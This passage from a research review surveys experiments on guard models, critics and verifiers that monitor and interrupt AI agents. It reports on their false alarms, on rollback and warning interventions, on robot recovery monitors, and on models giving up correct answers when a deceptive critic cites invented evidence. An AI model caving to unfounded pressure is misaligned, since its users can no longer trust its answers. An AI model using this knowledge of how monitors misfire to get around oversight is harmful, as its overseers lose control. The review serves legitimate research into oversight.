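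Guards also struggle when one rule changes the meaning of another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable conduct into a breach. The hardest has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that a model has to learn from the policy. A model passes a case only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven.

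| Model and method | Independent rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model that accepts written policies, almost never succeeded on interacting rules when it received the whole policy. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. Much of its difficulty therefore came from combining the policy's parts. A developer could avoid some of that difficulty by splitting the policy up, but this would require many more calls to the guard. For most models, exceptions caused the largest share of the errors on interacting rules. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase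 matched, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

Exact matching is strict. A guard that named five of six broken rules would fail the case, even though a system that blocks any violation would still take the right action. The labels in some benchmarks may also be too easy to guess. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting model that never saw the policy could separate violations from acceptable cases almost perfectly on DynaBench, another test of user-written policies, and very well on *SafePyramid*. High scores on such tests therefore don't prove that a guard applies the rules. Guessable labels make a test easier, so they can't explain the low scores.

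### From wrong verdicts to worse outputs

These tests measure only a guard model's verdicts, but a wrong verdict harms an output only through the intervention it triggers. In Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 would raise about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 harmless steps. The agent would lose all 50 of those actions if the software permanently blocked each flagged step, and none if it only recorded the objections. Only an experiment with a running agent can measure the loss from a warning or a retry.

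Errors on single steps also don't convert directly into failed tasks. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate in English is 7.1% per step. If false alarms were independent across steps, it would interrupt about half of all harmless ten-step tasks. But the Paris example shows that a guard's flags can cluster in particular tasks. The same rate would then interrupt fewer tasks, each of them more often.

These tests also take the policy as given, so they measure how well a guard applies its rules but not whether the rules suit the job. A filter that flagged every sum of money next to a deadline, and nothing else, would get a perfect score on a test of that rule, but it would withhold the rail company's correct message about a £42 refund.

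## Experiments with critics that interrupt a working agent

A critic that watches an agent has to judge unfinished work, and when the critic objects, the agent has to continue from where it was interrupted. Vasudev and colleagues tested this with three agents, and the effect on performance ranged from a small gain to a collapse.

### One small critic, three agents

Their critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict whether an agent's run would fail. As mentioned earlier, it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. This figure is its AUROC, usually written as 0.94, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged but push many more runs past a fixed alarm threshold.

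When the risk score passed 0.6, the software either rolled back the agent's last action or appended a warning that the action might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with recalibrated scores, which set off fewer alarms. They used 100 questions from HotPotQA (which require facts from more than one source), 30 tasks from GAIA (a test of general-purpose assistants), and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

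| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, recalibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotPotQA | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| GLM-4.7, HotPotQA | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | – | – |
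| Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, GAIA | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

MiniMax lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA, while GLM lost less than 4 on HotPotQA. Qwen gained up to 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where it fails about 94% of the time on its own.

Some of these results are more reliable than others. The experiment could dependably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 4 on ALFWorld and 12 on GAIA, which had only 30 tasks. MiniMax's losses far exceed those limits, but the other two agents' GAIA losses and Qwen's ALFWorld gain do not. Qwen's gain is also the best of four variants, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as a sign of direction, not a precise estimate.

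The paper attributes the contrast between GLM and MiniMax partly to the number of interruptions. Recalibration cut GLM's from 2.5 to 0.7 per task but left MiniMax's at 2.7. Yet GLM did just as well before recalibration. With raw scores and 2.5 interruptions per task, its HotPotQA score stayed at exactly 70.3% under rollback. How each agent reacts to an interruption therefore seems to matter more than how many it receives. The paper's pooled counts don't help much to settle this, because they show MiniMax recovering almost as many tasks as it lost (61 against 62), which is inconsistent with a fall of 26 points or more.

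### Interrupting at random

A critic could do damage because it interrupts at the wrong moments, or because interruptions do damage at almost any moment. To distinguish between these explanations, Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic with random rollbacks for Qwen on HotPotQA. One arm was a matched-rate control, which interrupted at random as often as the critic did.

| What triggered the rollback | Success |
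|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% |
| Chance, at 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| Chance, at 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| Chance, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| A rule allowing rollbacks only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| The critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| The critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

Random interruptions at the critic's rate lowered performance by 8 points. The critic did 2 to 5 points better than that, which suggests that its choice of moments was not the main problem. Its judgement may have prevented some of the damage, while the interruptions themselves produced most of it. The 2 to 5 points are uncertain because results vary by several points from run to run. At the same threshold of 0.6, the main experiment gave 54.7% instead of 51%.

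Changing the threshold didn't help. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9, and all of them left Qwen below 57%. The score rose from 43% at 0.5 to 54% at 0.7, then fell to 48% at 0.9. A higher threshold should mean fewer interruptions and a score closer to the baseline, so some of this variation is probably chance.

They then estimated how much rollback would help if the critic predicted failure perfectly and interrupted only the runs that would fail. Qwen would rise from 57% to 64.7%, GLM from 70.3% to 75% and MiniMax from 64% to 68%. Rollback did harm with the real critic, but it would bring a modest gain if it never interrupted a good run. Running every task twice and keeping the better result, again with perfect knowledge, would add 7 to 11 points. Both estimates count some chance differences between runs as rescues, but they suggest that a fresh attempt helps more than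 a mid-run rollback.

The wording of the objection mattered for MiniMax. Removing the text but keeping the intervention changed the scores of Qwen and GLM by less than 3 points, which is within the noise. A longer message, written for the situation, raised Qwen from 49.7% to 54%, still below its baseline, but lowered MiniMax from 36.7% to 24.7%. The template for the longer message opened with "STOP" and told the agent to try a different approach, so MiniMax may have been responding to a firmer order rather than to better advice.

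None of these arms used a critic better matched to the agent. The random control shows that this critic's rules were not the main source of harm for Qwen on HotPotQA, but MiniMax, which was harmed most, had no such control.

### Interrupting an answer that was already right

Every run that the critic turned from a success into a failure would otherwise have succeeded in its first or second step. For example, one question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen immediately answered "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which the benchmark marked wrong. On another question, it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf as the *Roseanne* star in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started a search, the critic objected to the search, and the agent used up all 18 steps without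 answering.

That second pattern accounts for much of the collapse in MiniMax's success rate. The share of HotPotQA questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which is more than its success rate fell.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend blocking interventions in the first two steps. Waiting until after step 5 saved part of Qwen's score on HotPotQA but erased the gain on ALFWorld. There, late warnings scored 5.8%, the same as no critic, and late rollbacks scored 4.3%. Early interruptions caused the harm on short questions, but they also produced any benefit seen on long tasks.

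### How a good predictor can know little about the run

In one of Qwen's HotPotQA runs, the critic interrupted the agent at least three times on 78 of 100 questions, although the agent would have failed only 42 without it. Despite its AUROC of 0.94, the critic therefore interrupted the agent this often on at least 36 questions the agent would have answered correctly.

A predictor can reach a high AUROC without using any information from the current run. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 3,492 attempts by seven models to fix software issues. A score based only on how many other models had failed an issue reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the agent's first 20 steps reached only about 0.62, and adding them to a predictor that used the issue's difficulty and the model's identity gave no measurable improvement. The score based on other models'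 failures did well because 99.7% of the pairs of attempts used to compute the AUROC came from different issues. A critic that recognises hard tasks will do well on such pairs, but a rollback or retry is less likely to help on a hard task.

This doesn't prove that the critic of Vasudev and colleagues learned only difficulty, since Shi and Assunção built their own predictors. But they point to similar results in other work, where restarting coding agents on a predictor's alarm raised success by only 0.2 points. The benefit of that restart system seems to be efficiency, since *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that it cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4%.

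Even an alarm about a real mistake may be unnecessary. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed, and reopened the airline's site. Individual agents corrected between a third and two thirds of their errors. A critic that objected to all 1,403 errors would have been right every time, but about half of its interruptions would have been unnecessary.

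### Branching a run from one point

When researchers compare two whole runs, they mix the effect of an interruption with every other difference between the runs. They can avoid much of this problem by returning an agent to the same point several times and trying a different action each time.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, interrupted a Qwen3-14B agent in ALFWorld with a "refresh", which made the agent look around again and showed it the result. In 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, and where its observations were correct, an immediate refresh caused 6 to fail. When the software had given the agent an observation from two steps earlier, refreshing raised success by 7.5 points, though the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

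They also tested which part of the refresh mattered. The table shows the net change in completed tasks out of 67.

| Intervention | Correct observation, immediate intervention | Outdated observation, intervention after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Look again and show the result | −6 | +9 |
| Look again but hide the result | −4 | +7 |
| Ask the agent to rethink its plan | −10 | +1 |

Most of the refresh's benefit and harm remained when its result was hidden. Eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued also succeeded with the result hidden. This fits the random-rollback finding that an interruption can change the outcome regardless of its content. The harm to healthy runs is less certain than the table suggests, because an immediate refresh had zero net effect in a separate group of 100 tasks.

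Zhang and colleagues used branching in *Calibration Is Not Control* to train a controller. They replayed an agent to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and recorded what happened if it continued, handed over to an expert or quit. An ordinary log contains only one of these outcomes. In the test on new household tasks described earlier, the controller trained on the branches succeeded more often than the one that responded to failure risk, and it called in GPT-5.4 on 35% of tasks rather than 48%. It succeeded on 45% of tasks, compared with 40% when GPT-5.4 was called every time, which suggests that handing over caused failures on some tasks the weaker agent would have finished.

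The gain depended on useful help being available. On HotPotQA, where the only intervention was for the same model to check its answer, the trained controller had no clear advantage. In a small household pilot, there was at most one point out of eight where letting the agent repair its own work beat letting it continue. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the online gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at the right time.

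### Branching a robot

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied the same idea in *RESCUE*, using two robot-control models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They saved the complete state of the simulated robot and its controller every 8 or 10 steps, then ran 128,340 branches from these points. In each branch, the robot either continued or followed a fixed recovery script. The script froze the arm, sometimes lowered it and let go of the object, then pulled back and returned control to the model. They calculated the cost of a full reset from the logs instead of simulating it.

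The researchers called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success from there at 50% or more. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT attempts on the main benchmark, only 14 had a recoverable point when the controller continued on its own, compared with 33 when the recovery script took over. But on two sets of tasks where the researchers had weakened the same controller, using the script was worse than letting the controller continue. It lowered the number of failures with a recoverable point from 50 to 43 of 51 on one set and from 51 to 41 of 87 on the other.

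For resets, the break-even calculation described earlier left little room for false alarms with either controller. Even a detector that caught every failure would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, and the real progress monitor raised them on about 7%. With OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task, about 28% more than never intervening. A fixed timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 added only 0.004.

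Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the monitors with never intervening and with a random alarm that went off as often as they did. To check the test itself, they added decoys, including a progress monitor with its score reversed. The table counts the comparisons in which a monitor was clearly cheaper.

| Monitor | Cheaper than never intervening | Cheaper than random alarms |
|---|---|---|
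| Five real monitors, combined | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Fixed-step clock | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Progress monitor, reversed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Decoy with access to the true outcomes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The last row shows that a good enough monitor could pass. The reversed monitor beat random alarms every time, even though its score pointed in the wrong direction. Random interruption did so much harm that beating this control proved very little. Only the comparison with never intervening showed whether a monitor was worth using.

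The real monitors would have passed on standard accuracy and timing measures in 61 of 75 verdicts. This is partly because every failure in the simulations was a timeout, so failed attempts were always the longest. A score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. When the researchers limited the progress monitor to an early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

Sending the robot into the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting it, cut the added overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly better than doing nothing on the main benchmark. With a weakened controller that failed 34% of the time, one monitor was clearly better than doing nothing. The results might also differ on real hardware, where a reset can take far longer.

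### Stronger critics and better advice

Vasudev and colleagues used a tiny critic with crude interventions. They also trained a version with 14 billion parameters, but it ranked runs slightly worse (AUROC 0.927), and they didn't use it to interrupt agents. Later studies with stronger critics and more detailed advice have found much larger gains.

In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol as a critic to review coding agents. The critic may stay silent, but if it objects, it must cite evidence, name one correction and state how to tell when the problem is solved. A separate call to the critic model audits the objection before the agent sees it. The table shows success rates in per cent for the agent Qwen3.8-27B.

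| Condition | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Critic without the audit | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Critic with the audit | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

The largest gain was 15 points on SWE-Bench Pro, for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. These gains exceed the 4 to 8 points that Vasudev and colleagues estimated for perfectly aimed rollbacks, so their ceiling is specific to their agents and interventions and does not apply to critics in general. Removing the audit had the largest effect on Terminal-Bench, where it eliminated two thirds of the improvement. However, Mei and colleagues did not include a random or placebo arm, or give the unguarded agent the extra computing power that the critic used.

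Among tasks that received an objection, the more capable agents were rescued from failure more often, but they also failed more often on tasks that they always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that these agents act on feedback more readily, which would make an unnecessary correction more harmful.

A larger critic isn't always better, either. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with only 4 billion parameters, rewarding it when the agent succeeded after its advice. The agent chose when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. With the small agent used in training, success on ALFWorld rose from 23.8% to 49.7%. The researchers then paired a larger agent, Qwen3.8-27B, with several critics.

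| Critic for Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K3, a much larger model, prompted to advise | 41.1 | 41.8 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Agent-RRM, trained on written critiques and scores | – | 48.4 | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| Trained critic, from questions with documents supplied | 55.9 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 75.6 |

MuSiQue and DeepDive test agents on research questions, and the other two test them on customer service. Kimi K3's advice helped in the retail tasks but lowered the airline score by 12 points. Agent-RRM, which was built to guide revisions of finished attempts, lowered it by 25. The trained critic did no harm in the airline tasks under the same rules for asking, so the interruption alone can't explain those losses, and what the critics wrote must have mattered, either directly or by changing how often the agent asked again.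 The trained critic was itself mismatched to DeepDive, which requires searching the web. With that critic, the agent averaged 4 points lower than with no critic, while with a version trained on Wikipedia searches it averaged 1 point higher. Those two differences are small enough to be chance, and the airline set has only 20 tasks, although the agent attempted each one eight times.

Other experiments also find that the content of a critique matters. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed a coding agent's critique at the same point in its run and found that the critique's meaning affected the agent's next correction. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a general objection with one that identified the faulty part of an agent's action. The specific objection reduced the false-block rate to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with the general one, but its rate on unfamiliar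 tasks was still 13.2%.

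## Experiments with reviewers and verifiers that prompt revisions

A reviewer that waits for finished work can judge the whole answer, but by then the model may already have a correct answer that a revision could make wrong. This happens when the reviewer objects to the correct answer, the model accepts the objection, and the new answer is wrong. In the formula d = f·b, d is the disruption rate, f is the chance of the false alarm, and b is the chance that the other two steps follow. If a reviewer objects to 20% of correct answers, the model changes its answer after half of those objections, and 80% of the changes produce a wrong answer, the disruption rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. A developer could lower it with a more accurate reviewer, a model that defers less readily, or a rule that keeps the original unless the revision is clearly better.

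### Two models reviewing each other's code

In some systems the reviewer writes the final version itself, so the original model has no chance to disagree. Xiang and colleagues used this arrangement in their code review experiment, which tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. Each model worked alone, reviewed its own drafts, and reviewed the other's drafts. Claude's pass rate fell when GPT-5.5 reviewed its drafts, as described earlier, but GPT-5.5's pass rate rose when Claude reviewed its drafts.

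| Writer and reviewer | Failing drafts fixed (r) | Working drafts broken (d) | Failure rate (p) | Break-even (p*) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30.0%) | 13 of 106 (12.3%) | 8.6% | 29.0% | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 (30.0%) | 3 of 106 (2.8%) | 8.6% | 8.6% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 (78.8%) | 5 of 83 (6.0%) | 28.4% | 7.1% | 71.6% → 89.7% |
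| GPT-5.5, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (63.6%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 28.4% | 10.2% | 71.6% → 84.5% |

The break-even rule necessarily gives the right sign in every row. The formula is more useful for applying one row's rates to another. If GPT-5.5 had treated Claude's drafts as it treated its own, fixing 63.6% of failures and breaking 7.2% of successes, Claude's pass rate would have fallen by only 1.1 points. It fell by 8.6, so Claude's high starting score explains little of the loss. The rest arose because GPT-5.5 fixed a smaller share of Claude's failures and broke a larger share of Claude's successes than it did with its own drafts.

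Each reviewer fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs, perhaps because the remaining errors were hard to find without running the code. Their results differed only because one reviewer broke 13 working programs and the other broke 3.

The instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes. They tell the reviewer to look for bugs, incorrect logic, missing edge cases or inefficiencies, and to return the original program if it is correct or an improved version if not. A correct program can still be inefficient, so these instructions can prompt edits to a program that already works. The reviewer must write out a complete program every time, without first deciding whether the draft needs changing. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking for that decision first, but they didn't test this.

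They also suggest that helpful reviews make small repairs while harmful ones rewrite the program. They didn't count rewrites, and their examples are mixed. GPT-5.5 did break one of Claude's programs by replacing a working method. But it broke one of its own by deleting a single check, and it fixed one of Claude's failures by changing the method completely. In one of Claude's 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the code.

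The 8.6-point loss is barely statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046), and the experiment tested only one pair of models. For those two models, Claude alone is fairly clearly the better practical choice, because it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer and cost about half as much ($0.23 per problem against $0.44).

### Repairing code against faulty tests

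Running code should give a reviewer better evidence than reading it, if the tests check the right behaviour. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had one model write a test for a reported bug and another repair the code. The test writer never sees the repair, and the repair model cannot change the test. The software accepts a test only if it fails on the original code. If a repair fails the test, the repair model sees the output and can revise up to five times, or submit the failing repair if it judges the test to be wrong. Once a repair passes, the software submits it for scoring against a hidden official test suite.

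A test can fail on buggy code and still be wrong. For example, a search function might crash when it finds nothing instead of returning an empty list. If the test writer assumes it should return an error message, the test will fail on the buggy code, as required, but also on a correct repair. A repair model that relies on the test will then replace the empty list with an error message.

To measure how often tests were free of this kind of problem, Tao and colleagues also ran each test on the project's official repair. They counted a test as reliable if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the official repair. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Both repair models are versions of Qwen3.5-35B, one with extra training in repairing code and responding to tests.

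| Source of the tests | Reliable tests | Bugs fixed, original repair model | Bugs fixed, trained repair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Taken from the official suite | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

This experiment covers the full claim because it compares the same repair model with no tests, poor tests and better tests. Better tests raised the original model's score, while poor tests lowered it by a net 3.9 points. The poor tests must therefore have turned a correct repair into a wrong one on at least 3.9% of the bugs. Training the repair model only reduced the loss to 3.7 points.

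The tests didn't have to be very reliable to help. A straight line between the second and third rows puts the break-even point at about 41% to 45% reliable tests, although two points give only a rough estimate. Unreliable tests do damage in this system when they reject correct repairs. They are harmless when they pass a wrong repair, because the software would have submitted the same repair without a test.

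Tests can also be too narrow to help much. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the repairs, the tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while tests from the official suite raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that coverage explains the difference. SWE-bench Pro has an average of 14 official tests of the requested change per bug, compared with 3 in SWE-bench Verified, and each generated test focuses on one behaviour.

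The test writer was trained only on Python. It wrote reliable tests for 66.7% of bugs in Rust code but only 2.4% in Java code, far below the 22.2% rate at which tests did harm in Python. The Java tests might still do little damage, because the software discards any test that doesn't fail on the buggy code, but Tao and colleagues didn't measure repairs in Java. Their gains elsewhere also came with extra computing for writing tests and revising, which the model without tests didn't get.

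### GPT-4 checking its own answers

Earlier work found much larger losses when a model reviewed its own answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks. The fourth puzzle is Blocksworld with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones.

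Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an answer and then judge it in a separate query. If GPT-4 found a fault, it tried again with its criticism included in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with using a sound verifier, a program that always accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Program replies "wrong" | Program checks, question repeated unchanged |
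|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 20.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 95.8% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97.1% | 10% | 9% |

The rejection rates come from a separate test of GPT-4's judgement, in which it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A checker with that error rate sends almost every correct answer back for revision. In ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected far fewer correct plans, self-checking raised its score by 15 points. In the Game of 24, the score fell by only two problems, which could be chance.

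These results show that review may not help even when a model fails often. GPT-4 failed 84% of the colouring problems on its first attempt, but it corrected so few of those failures during review that it lost more correct answers than it gained.

With the sound verifier, scores rose in all four puzzles. Most of the gain remained when Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and asked the same question up to 15 times until the verifier accepted an answer. GPT-4 therefore benefited mainly from more attempts and a reliable signal to stop. Detailed feedback made a clear difference only in Blocksworld, where pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

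GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct answers even when it got the calculation right. Given Game of 24 expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. The model in this study dates from 2023, and newer models can be much better at reviewing themselves. For example, GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own programs.

### Giving up a correct answer under criticism

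If a reviewer objects to every answer, the false-alarm rate is 100%, and the disruption rate depends entirely on how the model responds. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, instructing each model to assess the criticism carefully and revise only when the criticism warranted it.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o answered 96.5% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 76.0% after a critic raised a stock objection with no reasons, such as "This answer doesn't seem correct", and to 54.6% when the critic invented studies and statistics. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, lost only about 5 points after the stock objection and 2 after the invented evidence.

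The invented evidence led GPT-4o to correct 58% of its original errors. But it had made very few errors, and it also gave up about 45% of its correct answers, a figure calculated from the scores. At those rates, a critic that always objects would help only if the model initially got more than about 44% of the questions wrong.

The recovery rate also overstates how useful the critic was. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may pick the right one by chance, and on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, switching from the wrong option always gives the right one. After the same kind of criticism, GPT-4o recovered 66% of its errors on WinoGrande but only 3.6% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without options.

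Real sources can be just as misleading. Ming and colleagues collected questions for which a web search consistently turned up support for a wrong answer. One question was which product manufacturers can make using petroleum as a raw material. The expected answer is plastic bottles, but the critic argues for aluminium cans, citing a refinery that turns crude oil into a material used in aluminium smelting. That evidence is real, but it doesn't show that plastic bottles are the wrong answer. Most of the stronger models lost over half their accuracy on such questions, with o4-mini again the exception.

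A stronger critic did more harm in this experiment. Qwen2.5-32B's score on the science questions fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it acted as its own critic, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the critic. GPT-4.1 had to object to everything, and its objections were probably more convincing than Qwen's. By contrast, Claude was free to return a program unchanged when it reviewed GPT-5.5's code, and its success depended on that.

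Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, tested which words make a model change its answer. They took 20 correct answers to questions about cause and effect from each of six models. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of its 20 answers, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned 1, and the other models abandoned none. These samples are too small to rank the models. The results table is also unreliable, since it gives rates of 0.5% and 8% for another kind of feedback, neither of which is possible with 20 answers.

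A later ablation in the same paper, run in April 2026, tested each kind of feedback on about 49 correct answers. The last column estimates how GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy would change if every answer received that kind of feedback, given that the model got 12.5% of the questions wrong.

| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo's errors corrected | GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers lost | GPT-5.2's correct answers lost | Estimated change for GPT-4 Turbo |
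|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 0% | +1.3 points |
| Told it was incorrect, no reasons | 81.8% | 30.6% | 30.0% | −16.6 points |
| Critique of its causal reasoning | 55.9% | 0% | 0% | +7.0 points |
| The same critique, plus told it was incorrect | 84.7% | 10.2% | 27.1% | +1.7 points |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was wrong corrected the most errors, but it also lost the most correct answers. Software that turns every uncertain flag into "your answer is incorrect" could therefore do much more harm than software that describes a possible problem and leaves revision optional. The 7-point estimate is optimistic because losing none of 49 correct answers is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 6%, which would cancel most of the gain.

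The figures for GPT-5.2 are harder to interpret. Its error rate on the benchmark rose from 3.7% in February to about 99% in April with the same prompt. Chang and Geng say the model behind the service may have changed and warn against comparing the two runs.

### A critic that stays the same while the model learns

The agents that Li and colleagues trained also revised finished attempts. After each attempt, the critic wrote a diagnosis based on the agent's actions and score, and the agent restarted the task with that advice. As described earlier, agents with a frozen critic did worse than agents with no critic in three of eight comparisons.

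The smaller agent's training curves give some support to the idea that a frozen critic becomes outdated. In the online shop, the agent with the frozen critic seemed to do well at first, but its progress slowed and the agent with the learning critic overtook it. Li and colleagues suggest that later errors were subtler and the old advice no longer suited them. In the science laboratory, where the frozen critic did the most harm, the scoring may also have contributed. Completing any main step out of order counts as a failure there, so advice that disrupts a working sequence could be especially harmful.

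Staleness may not be the only problem with the frozen critic. If Li and colleagues froze it from the start, as their description suggests, it also never learned to give useful advice. A fairer test of staleness would train a critic alongside an early version of the agent, freeze the critic, and then use it with a later version.

The learning critic earned a reward based on the agent's score before its advice, s₀, and after it, s₁, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

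reward = ln[(1.1 − s₀)/(1.1 − s₁)]

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. The critic likewise loses more for spoiling nearly perfect work than for making a poor attempt slightly worse. When Li and colleagues rewarded the plain change in score instead, the smaller agent's laboratory score fell from 82.88 to 78.55, just below the 79.14 it reached with no critic. Even a critic that keeps learning may need a strong incentive to leave good work intact.

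### Where critique helps

Critique has produced large gains in models' scores on theoretical physics problems. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) used three graduate-level textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. One model attempted a problem, a second criticised the attempt, and a third scored it out of 100. With the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as both solver and critic, the average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last. An 8-billion-parameter version gained about as much with the same critic.

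Like GPT-5.5 in the code review experiment, the solvers had plenty of room to improve. The critic could also see the reference solution, which few reviewers can do in practice, although it was instructed not to reveal the answer. The scoring model ended the session as soon as an attempt passed, so the critic could not lead the solver to abandon a solution that the scorer had accepted. This protects good answers much as a sound verifier does.

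Some of the 13-point gain may therefore have come from further attempts and a reliable stopping point, as it did in GPT-4's puzzles. Niarchos and colleagues didn't compare the critic with plain retries, so it's unclear how much the advice itself helped. The problems also come from published textbooks, so the models may have seen the solutions in training.

Even a critic that had the solution couldn't always help. On the hardest problem, from a string theory textbook, the larger DeepSeek model passed in 41.7% of runs and the smaller one in 34.0%. Both tended to stop improving at a score of about 63. The critic could find the errors by comparing the attempt with the solution, so the difficulty was probably in fixing them.

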